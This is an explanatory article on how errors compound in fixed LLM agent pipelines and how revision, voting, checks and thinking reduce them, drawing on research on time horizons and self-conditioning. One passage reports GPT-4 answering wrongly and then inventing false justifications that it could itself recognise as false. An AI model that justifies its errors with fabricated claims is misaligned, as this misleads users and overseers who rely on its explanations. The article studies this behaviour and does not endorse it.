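# How errors accumulate in fixed LLM agent pipelines, and what changes when earlier steps can be revised

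## What a fixed pipeline is and what it cannot change

In a fixed linear pipeline, a designer splits a long task into steps, writes instructions for each step and sets their order in advance. A large language model then carries out each step once, working from the output of the previous step. People use such pipelines to write reports, build software, draft contracts and analyse company accounts. If the model makes a mistake in the first step, the later steps build on it, and the pipeline cannot return to the first step to correct it. How much harm this does depends on three things that are easily confused: how the model produces text, what information each step passes on, and how good any checks are.

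### How a model writes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to compute how likely each possible next token is after any given passage. A token is a short word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model's context is the text it has to work with at a given moment, which includes the user's request, any instructions and documents that the surrounding software supplies, and whatever the model has written so far. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so in each call it can use only the facts in its current context and what it learned in training.

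To write, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token according to them, adds it to the context and starts again. The probability of a three-token text is therefore a product:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Each factor depends only on what comes before it. *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) describes the mask that enforces this, which lets the model use a token's own position and earlier ones but blocks all later ones.

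Suppose a model is writing about a firm that opened in 1987 and has written "founded in 19". It assigns "87" a high probability and "78" a low one, but happens to sample "78". That token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. The model cannot remove it because the model is forward-only, meaning it can add output but cannot change what it has already produced. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) contrasts this with another family of language models, which predict many positions at once, evaluate their confidence, corrupt some of the text again and repeat. The limit therefore applies to a particular type of model, but nearly all the systems discussed below use that type.

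The limit is also narrower than it sounds. A model can write "correction: 1987" two lines later, and then its context contains both dates. A thinking model, which writes out reasoning before it answers, can catch the slip in the reasoning and leave it out of the answer. And any program can call the model a second time, supply the whole page and ask for a new version, which the model then writes from the first word. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes earlier predictions as difficult to revisit, which is weaker than impossible. (How a model behaves once its own mistakes stand in its context is a separate matter, known as self-conditioning.)

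### Stages and handoffs

A stage is one LLM call or agent with its own task and input. A handoff passes one stage's output to the next stage as input.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, reserve the word "agent" for a system that pursues a goal in a closed loop, in which it observes, tracks the state of the task, decides, acts, and adapts to the result. Their definition excludes single model calls and fixed scripts. Pipeline builders use the word more loosely, for almost any model call that has been given a role. An agent inside a pipeline may choose its own web searches, but it doesn't choose which stage runs next. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, treats this as the defining feature of sequential orchestration, where the order "isn't a choice given to agents in the process". (The same guide uses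 "handoff" in another sense, for an agent that decides to transfer a task to a specialist.) Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, likewise define a fixed workflow as one whose developers set the logic at design time, so that each agent decides only within its own node.

The controlling program makes the work forward-only a second time. It runs stage two, then stage three, and has no instruction to rerun stage two based on what stage three found. The model doesn't require this restriction, and the designer could remove it by adding the instruction.

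A comparison from mathematics shows how independent the two levels are. In *Enhancing Mathematical Problem Solving in LLMs through Execution-Driven Reasoning Augmentation*, Basarkar, Barnes and colleagues (2026) criticise two earlier multi-agent systems, Cumulative Reasoning and MACM, because their sequential structure only lets reasoning move forward. Their own system stores the reasoning as a computer program. It runs the program, gives the model the output and a list of past mistakes, and asks for a revised program or a signal to stop. It allows at most two rounds of review, with up to two error fixes after each. They test both designs on the same models, all of which write left to right. Their system differs in that it keeps the program and calls the model again to revise it.

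### Two real sequences

MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) imitates a software company. A Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. An Architect turns that document into file lists, data structures and interface definitions, a Project Manager assigns the tasks, an Engineer writes the code, and a QA Engineer writes tests for it. All five are language models with different instructions. They post their documents to a shared message pool, and each role subscribes to the documents it needs, so the Engineer can compare its code with the original requirements as well as the design.

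A later role in a fixed pipeline may be able to read an earlier document without being able to change it. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in the original release of MetaGPT, which it uses as a comparison system. The first three roles decide which files to write, what each will contain and in what order to write them, all before any code has run. If it becomes clear during coding that two functions should share a helper, the procedure has no way to revise the plan.

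*Multimodal DeepResearcher* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a report writer with four stages. The first searches the web over several rounds and condenses the pages into a set of "learnings" with references. The second converts sample reports by human experts into plain text, replacing each chart with a structured description. The third writes an outline and a style guide for the charts. The last uses all of this to write the report and code each chart. A second model then examines a screenshot of the chart and can send it back for changes up to three times. This loop can fix a clipped label or an ugly colour, but it cannot change the learnings, so a chart based on a wrong number in them will still be wrong after the revisions.

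### A wrong founding date

Suppose a user asks for a short history of a firm that makes bicycle parts, and the pipeline has four stages: research, outline, draft and edit. The firm's website correctly gives the founding year as 1987. The research stage has that page in its context but writes 1978 in its notes.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a financial pipeline whose handoffs follow the strict rule. A researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer work in turn, and each agent after the first receives only its predecessor's text, without source documents or any indication of how certain a figure is.

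| Stage | What it can see | What it can change | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The request and the web pages it retrieves | Its notes, until it hands them on | The accuracy of the pages |
| Outline | The notes | The choice and order of sections, and the facts listed under each | That the notes match the pages |
| Draft | The outline, with its listed facts | Wording, emphasis, the links between facts | Every date, and the plan itself |
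| Edit | The draft | Any sentence of the draft | Every fact that the draft does not itself contradict |

The outline stage receives "founded 1978" and plans a section on how the young firm came through the recession of the early 1980s. The draft stage writes plausible sentences for that section. It also calculates that the firm opened its first office abroad, in 1990, twelve years after its founding, though the true interval is three years. The edit stage checks the draft for consistency and passes it, because 1978 to 1990 is twelve years and the recession is dated correctly.

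Suppose the model in the edit stage happens to have learned the right year in training. It can replace 1978 with 1987 in the opening sentence, correct "twelve" to "three", and delete the section on the recession, since the firm did not yet exist. But it cannot rerun the research stage to find out what happened in the firm's real early years, or rerun the outline stage to rebalance a history that has lost a section. The early choice still shapes the work after the error is corrected, which is one form of lock-in.

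In this example, the edit stage has no evidence against 1978 and no way to return the draft to the stage that wrote it. A designer can supply either one alone. If the firm's web page were in its context, the edit stage could detect the wrong year and correct the text as just described, without returning the draft. If it could return the draft to the research stage but didn't have the web page, it would have no evidence that it should. Rereading the page would not help if the page gave the wrong year.

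### Retries, graphs and agent loops

Many fixed pipelines contain small loops. MetaGPT's Engineer tests its code and retries up to three times, much as the report writer redoes its charts. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, still classes a rule like "if retrieval fails, retry once" as static, because the designer wrote it into the template. A local retry repairs a stage's output to pass that stage's own test. An outline stage that retries until it has exactly five sections will carry 1978 through every attempt. A gate, which is a check at the handoff that can stop or correct an output before the next stage uses it, can catch errors that a local retry misses, but only if it checks for them.

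A pipeline is also the simplest case of a graph, in which the nodes are stages and the arrows show which stage depends on which. More complex graphs can branch, rejoin and loop. An arrow from the research stage to the edit stage would let the editor compare the draft with the notes, although the notes in this case contain the same error. An arrow from the edit stage back to research would let work move backward as well as forward. Yue and colleagues classify graphs mainly by whether they are complete before the system goes into use or the system selects, generates or edits them for a particular run, rather than by whether they loop.

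LATTE, the system that Mieczkowski and colleagues propose, belongs to the second group, and it shows that a system can revise earlier work without a backward arrow in its graph. Its worker agents can add tasks they discover while working, and a lead agent can reassign stalled work or insert a verification step. The graph never contains a cycle, and no operation reopens a finished task. But when a finished function fails its tests, the lead can add a task to repair it, and the agent that takes the task edits the same file.

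An agent loop has no prescribed sequence of stages. The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes "workflows", where code written in advance directs the model, from "agents", where the model directs its own process and use of tools. In the bicycle firm example, an agent might find a photograph of the opening day, dated 1987, while it is drafting. It could then search again, correct its notes file and rewrite the first section, though nothing guarantees that it would. It would make these changes by adding tokens to its context, so the old date would remain there even after the file had changed.

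### Why people build fixed pipelines

One reason to use a fixed pipeline is that its cost is easier to predict. Four stages that each make one call add up to four calls, so a developer can estimate the price and the waiting time before the first run. An agent loop may take five steps or fifty. Anthropic warns of higher costs and compounding errors in agents, and mentions a maximum number of iterations as a common way to keep control. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable and consistent. It also explains that splitting a task makes each call easier, so the designer accepts a longer wait in return for accuracy.

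Pipelines are also easier to debug because every handoff leaves text that a person can read. A developer who finds 1978 in the finished history can trace it back through the draft, the outline and the notes to see where the year first appears. Microsoft adds that developers can test each agent separately and give each one a different model. Yue and colleagues value static designs because people can inspect, constrain and benchmark them under a stable budget, and can check them before deployment. They consider a static design sufficient when the space of possible designs is small enough to search, the evaluation is trustworthy and the work is repetitive. But they caution that a fixed design, no matter how well tuned, cannot detect when a case needs a different one.

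Another reason to fix the order of steps is to encode a human procedure. Hong and colleagues based MetaGPT's sequence on the standard operating procedures of software companies, and had the roles exchange structured documents instead of conversing freely, to reduce ambiguity. Microsoft's example is a law firm whose pipeline selects a contract template, adapts the clauses, reviews the contract for compliance and rates its risks. Both orders are sensible, but people who follow them can also go back. In a law office, a compliance reviewer who finds that the contract rests on the wrong template can return to the colleague who chose it. A pipeline can't return to an earlier step unless someone programs it to. Microsoft's guide advises against the sequential pattern when the work requires backtracking, or when an early stage may produce poor output and there is no reasonable way to keep later stages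 from using it.

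## How small error rates compound over many steps

A pipeline that cannot return to an earlier step has only one chance to get each step right. Suppose a task takes n steps and the model carries out each of them correctly with probability p, the step accuracy. The chance that two steps both come out right is p × p, and the chance that all n do is

P(all n steps correct) = pⁿ

If each step is correct 95 percent of the time, a 20-step chain finishes without an error about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 100-step chain does so about 37 percent of the time. The figures are close because both chains average one error (20 × 0.05 and 100 × 0.01), and a long chain that averages one error has about a 1/e, or 37 percent, chance of having none.

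To find how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to some level s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length.

| Step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps | under 1 step |
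| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50 percent horizon, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50 percent chance of success, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer, though the gain looks small on a test made of separate questions. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests give a false impression of slowing progress for this reason. Requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 percent shortens the chain a model can complete to about one sixty-ninth of its length.

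Here n is the number of places where an error can enter, and one stage may contain many of them. The pipeline that writes the history of the bicycle-parts firm has four stages, and if each succeeds 95 percent of the time, all four succeed 81 percent of the time. But if the research stage copies 50 facts into its notes with 99 percent accuracy for each, the notes will be free of copying errors only 61 percent of the time when the outline stage begins.

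### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that their errors are independent, that the task needs every step, and that nothing repairs an error. Real work violates all four assumptions, which can make the actual success rate higher or lower than the formula predicts.

When steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success is the product of their separate accuracies, and one weak step can largely determine the result. A pipeline with nineteen steps at 0.99 accuracy and one at 0.5 succeeds 41 percent of the time. The average accuracy is 0.9655, so a designer who used the average for all twenty steps would expect 50 percent. Perfecting the nineteen good steps would raise the actual success rate only to 50 percent, which is a reason to measure each step separately before improving any of them.

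Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose the model never errs on half of a pipeline's tasks and has a step accuracy of 0.9 on the other half. The average step accuracy is still 0.95, but 56 percent of 20-step tasks now succeed instead of 36 percent, because many of the errors occur in tasks that have already failed. Multiplying step accuracies works if each step succeeds with probability p given that every earlier step went right, which is a weaker condition than independence. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to prove a lower bound on the reliability of long chains. Clustering violates this condition too, because a chain that has gone well for ten steps is probably an easy one.

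Many steps do not matter to the result. If only 5 of the 20 steps affect whether the bicycle history is accurate, and the rest concern wording, the relevant exponent is 5 and the chance of an accurate history is 77 percent. Repair helps even more. If something corrects four in every five errors before later work depends on them, a step accuracy of 0.95 becomes 0.99 in effect, and 20 steps succeed 82 percent of the time. (A real checker misses some errors and introduces others, so its benefit is harder to calculate.)

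### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

At a New York University debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes from left to right. LeCun applied the formula to single tokens. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37 percent of the time. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

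The arithmetic is valid, but e depends on what counts as an error. For example, a model might write "founded in 1978" and then, two lines later, "correction: 1987". If an answer that contains a correction counts as correct, this slip is not an error, and e is much lower than the rate at which the model makes slips. If such an answer counts as wrong, the formula gives the chance of a text with no slips at all, which is not what most users need. The risk of error also varies greatly within a text. In a sentence about when a firm was founded, nearly all of the risk is in the digits of the year.

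Sinha and colleagues start from the same formula, citing LeCun's slide for its assumptions, but reach the opposite conclusion. The exponential decline in n rules out long tasks only if e stays the same, and small reductions in e greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. They tested how many numbers a model could look up in a list and add together in one turn while still getting the right total at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5, with reasoning enabled, managed 2,176. If the errors were independent and none could be repaired, that result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number, and each number takes several tokens to process. LeCun's argument has failed as a forecast about models that write left to right.

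The formula describes a strict pipeline better, because an error in the research notes is nearly permanent there. How well it applies depends on what the designer lets later stages see and do.

### When one error makes the next more likely

The formula pⁿ gives the chance that a run has no errors, so it doesn't depend on what happens after the first error. But the number of errors also matters, since a report with one wrong date is better than a report with ten. That number depends on whether each error makes others more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that it does in models that answer without reasoning first, an effect called self-conditioning.

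Liu and colleagues give a simple model of the growth. Let q be the chance of failure at a step when all the steps before it were correct. Suppose that earlier failures add to this chance in proportion to a constant c, so that the overall chance of failure at step t is

q_t ≈ q + c × (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_{t−1})

Subtracting this equation from the one for step t + 1 leaves q_{t+1} − q_t ≈ c × q_t. Each step's chance of failure is therefore 1 + c times that of the step before, and

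q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 1 percent and c at 0.05, the chance that a step fails rises to 2.5 percent at step 20 and 11 percent at step 50. A run of 50 steps contains 2.1 errors on average, compared with 0.5 when c is 0. The chance of a flawless run is 61 percent in both cases.

These values of q and c are invented for illustration. Liu and colleagues do not fit the recurrence to data, and offer it only as an intuition for how errors carry forward through the context. They note that it fails once the predicted probabilities reach one, which happens here at about step 95. The recurrence assumes that earlier errors never fade and that their effects add up, whereas a real model may ignore an old mistake or fail completely after a single bad one.

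Research on imitation learning had reached a related result long before language models became common. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. A program that learns to steer from a careful driver's recordings sees few examples of a car near the verge. When a small error takes it there, it has little to copy and is likely to steer worse. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if such a program errs at an average rate ε in the situations the expert meets, and each bad step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to

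T² × ε

Over T steps, the program leaves the expert's path with a total probability of at most Tε, and after leaving it can do badly at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The average number of bad steps is therefore at most T²ε. If the program always recovered immediately, the average would be only Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 bad steps, compared with an average of 0.1 if recovery is immediate.

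The quadratic figure is a worst case. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell let the program act, asked the expert what to do in the situations the program reached, and trained it on the answers. With this training, the bound grows in proportion to T, as long as a single mistake does only limited damage before the program can recover. A long task therefore produces quadratic growth only when the program cannot recover from its mistakes.

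### Voting at every step

A system can also make the first error less likely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write the whole solution at once usually succeed with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always fail with more.

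Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. The call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the resulting position. For each step, the program then does the following:

1. It asks the model for an answer and discards the answer if it is too long or has the wrong format.
2. It counts each remaining answer as one vote and keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
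3. It accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next step.

To see why this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image swaps every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse, so it contains k more wrong votes than right ones, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to one, and

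P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, the chance that all are correct is this quantity to the power s. At a step accuracy of 0.99, a single vote is right with odds of 99 to 1, and every extra vote in the required lead multiplies those odds by 99. Over a million steps, the formula gives:

| Required lead k | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no errors | Model calls per step |
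|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from two votes to four doubles the number of calls and makes a chain that was almost certain to fail nearly certain to succeed. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

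Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning phase, and a required lead of three votes. The model's error rate on short answers was on the order of one in 1,000, but MAKER completed every move correctly. MAKER is a fixed linear pipeline because it never revises a move after choosing it. A fixed pipeline can therefore be extremely reliable if each step is small and the system can correct its answer before passing it on.

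The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each step has one right answer, so the program can compare votes character by character. The position of the disks provides all the information needed for the next step. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. By contrast, an outline for a company history has many acceptable versions, so two good outlines would almost never match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

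Even on the puzzle, the steps have to be small. If one call produces many moves, votes match only when all their moves match, and under the same assumptions the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. At a step accuracy of 0.99, calls that each produce 1,000 moves would multiply the total cost by about 23,000.

Voting also depends on errors that differ from one sample to the next. If a step misleads the model into giving the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win. The formula gives the right answer a 23 percent chance with a required lead of three, and less than 2 percent with a lead of ten. One such step would be enough to ruin a million-step chain.

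The experiment nearly ran into this problem. In a preliminary test on 10,000 sampled steps, two separate runs of the model never erred on the same step. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce, especially when the program accepted very long answers or tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number of shared errors, but one move still needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

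If the research stage misread the founding date by chance, as 1978 instead of 1987, voting in that stage would probably fix it. If the web page itself gave 1978, voting wouldn't help, because every vote would be for the wrong year. Voting in the outline stage would be too late to fix the date in either case.

### Half-lives and time horizons

The formula requires the number of steps, but nobody can say exactly how many steps a real task has. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The models in these tests work as agents with tools, so unlike a strict pipeline, they can retry and correct themselves.

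Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether METR's early results fitted a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The chance that an agent fails in the next moment, given that it has not yet failed, is called the hazard. If the hazard is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, as pⁿ does with the number of steps, and the time horizon is a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

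Under this rule, the 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He found that exponential curves fitted the models' results about as well as METR's own curves, which have an extra parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

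The results for people looked different. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict about 6 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the pattern might come from pooling people of different ability. A similar problem could affect the models' results, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

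In the mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier, 5 percent of all tasks fail at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and only about 1 percent of the remaining tasks fail at the next step. The hazard therefore seems to fall, even though it stays the same for each task.

Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that later analyses used curves that allow the hazard to rise or fall, and the fitted hazard fell for models and, more steeply, for people. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao proves that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because every METR-style curve that suggests a falling hazard could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises.

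Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether failures come from differences between tasks or from chance. If tasks differ but chance plays no part, a model that solves a task once will solve it every time, whereas if failure is a matter of chance, repeated runs will often disagree. Zhao applied this idea to METR's public records and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and the results for all five leading models in the older set of records suggested a rising one. But the inference assumes that the opening minutes of a long task are as hard as the same work would be as a separate task.

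In METR's newest figures, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. These figures do not settle the shape of the curve, but if the hazard were constant, the chance of failing in each hour of human work would have fallen from one in two to about one in 40. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Under the same assumption, a 27-hour model would have an 80 percent horizon of just under 9 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 23 minutes.

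Nobody has checked the last of these numbers. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent ones. The trend in horizons is better established than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a ten-hour horizon might really be as short as four hours or as long as 23.

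Zhao also tested directly whether the same steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. Each step in the task multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The biggest single cause of the gap in both models was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, even though it added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

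Step accuracy can therefore fall because a task is longer, even before the model has made a mistake, so a designer cannot reliably predict accuracy over n steps by measuring step accuracy on short tasks and raising it to the power n. This favours dividing a long task into stages with short inputs. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the model's error rate returned to about the level of a short task. However, a stage in a fixed pipeline has to start from the previous stage's output, even if that output is wrong.

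## Why a language model builds on its own mistakes

A stage that starts from wrong text usually continues in agreement with it, for the same reason that it agrees with correct text. Suppose the context gives the founding year of the bicycle-parts firm as 1978 instead of 1987, and the year of its first office abroad as 1990. When the model writes how many years lay between them, it assigns a high probability to "twelve" and a low one to "three", because intervals in its training texts nearly always match the dates around them. The same calculation would favor "three" if the context gave 1987, and nothing in it identifies 1978 as an error.

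A correction affects later text the same way an error does, by becoming part of the context from which the model predicts each token. If the model writes that a firm opened in 1978 and then adds "correction: 1987", the context contains both years and the word "correction". That word is often enough to make the model use 1987 from then on, since writers who correct a date go on to use the new one. But the model first has to write the correction, and the probability that it does also depends on the context. After a fluent sentence about a firm that opened in 1978, the most likely continuation is another sentence about the firm.

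### Exposure bias and snowballing

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the text a model learns from and the text it has to continue in use. During basic training, the model predicts each token of a page from the tokens that really precede it. If it favours "78" where the page has "87", the training adjusts its probabilities, but the next prediction still starts from "87". In use, the model continues from its own tokens, including mistakes that it rarely met in training. The steering program trained only on careful drivers had the same problem near the edge of the road. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. The model writes whole texts and learns from a score for the result, so it practises continuing from its own output.

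In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how one early mistake can lead to others within a single answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a given state and college ever existed, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models gave their verdict in the first token more than 95 percent of the time. These problems take more steps than a model can do while computing one token, so the verdict was often wrong, and the model then made false claims to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is actually 9,685, and in a separate session GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

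In such separate sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of the false claims from its own explanations, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The models' accuracy on the original questions (40 and 17 percent) is less informative, because every question in a set had the same right answer, and a model that habitually gave the other answer would fail them all. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, the models got every senator question right, and they got at most 10 percent of the prime questions and 30 percent of the flight questions wrong. But about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could recognise as false, because an error in the reasoning could also snowball.

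In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found the same pattern in newer models by checking individual claims in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to lack support after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it was 1.71 times as likely. After a supported claim, 29 percent of the larger model's claims lacked support, compared with 74 percent of the smallest model's. This implies rates of about 50 and 80 percent after an unsupported claim, so the larger model was still more accurate after a mistake. A hard topic could make both claims wrong, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

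Later false claims were also harder to detect. A common way to detect false claims is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ, on the theory that a model varies its answer when it is guessing. This signal was about 30 percent weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series.

### The running-sum experiments

An answer about senators or cities depends on what the model has learned, so it is hard to tell how much harm the earlier mistake did. Sinha and colleagues therefore designed a task that requires almost no knowledge and no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the program gives the model a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model is given the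 plan, as a sequence of words, and the knowledge, as a dictionary, so it only has to carry out the steps.

Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. In this invented example, the model makes two errors:

| Turn | Word and number | Correct total | Model's total | Model's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, 12 | 12 | 12 | correct |
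| 2 | river, −40 | −28 | −18 | wrong |
| 3 | chair, 25 | −3 | 7 | correct |
| 4 | stone, 31 | 28 | 37 | wrong |

The total in turn 3 is wrong only because the model carried over the error from turn 2. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new errors more often.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which answered without thinking first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5 percent or lower to produce that result. The models did lookups and additions almost perfectly when each was a separate task, but began to fail when they had to look up numbers while also keeping a running total.

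Accuracy could fall because the chat gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, the longer context is responsible. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the mistakes, because the length stays the same.

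Both effects appeared, but only the effect of a longer history shrank in larger models. With a fully correct history, very large non-thinking models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100, but they became less accurate as the researchers added wrong answers to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from a normally useful ability to follow the pattern of a few worked examples in a prompt, which is stronger in larger models. A model may follow the pattern in a history full of wrong totals in the same way.

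An old error can persist even if the model makes no new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a ledger of 400 records and number them as it went. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model counted correctly from the false number, much as the draft stage correctly counts twelve years from 1978. When the test program stated the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. This correction was possible only because the program had the true count.

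Two other kinds of reminder made the count fail in every run: irrelevant text before each record, and a list of the records already processed. The list did help the model to recognise repeated records.

### What reduces self-conditioning

Thinking removed the effect in the running-sum task. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trains these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

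A model can ignore its earlier answers only if it still has the original inputs. In this experiment, the dictionary and all the earlier words remained in the context, so a thinking model could recompute the total from them. An outline stage that receives "founded 1978" without the web page cannot check the date against its source, however long it thinks.

Gemma3-12B also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the shorter the history, the better it did. Old turns are easy to remove in a running sum because the last total contains everything the next step needs from them. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) recommends removing old turns for agents too. It found that replacing them with summaries made models answer more readily but less accurately, in part because the summaries presented uncertain points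 as definite.

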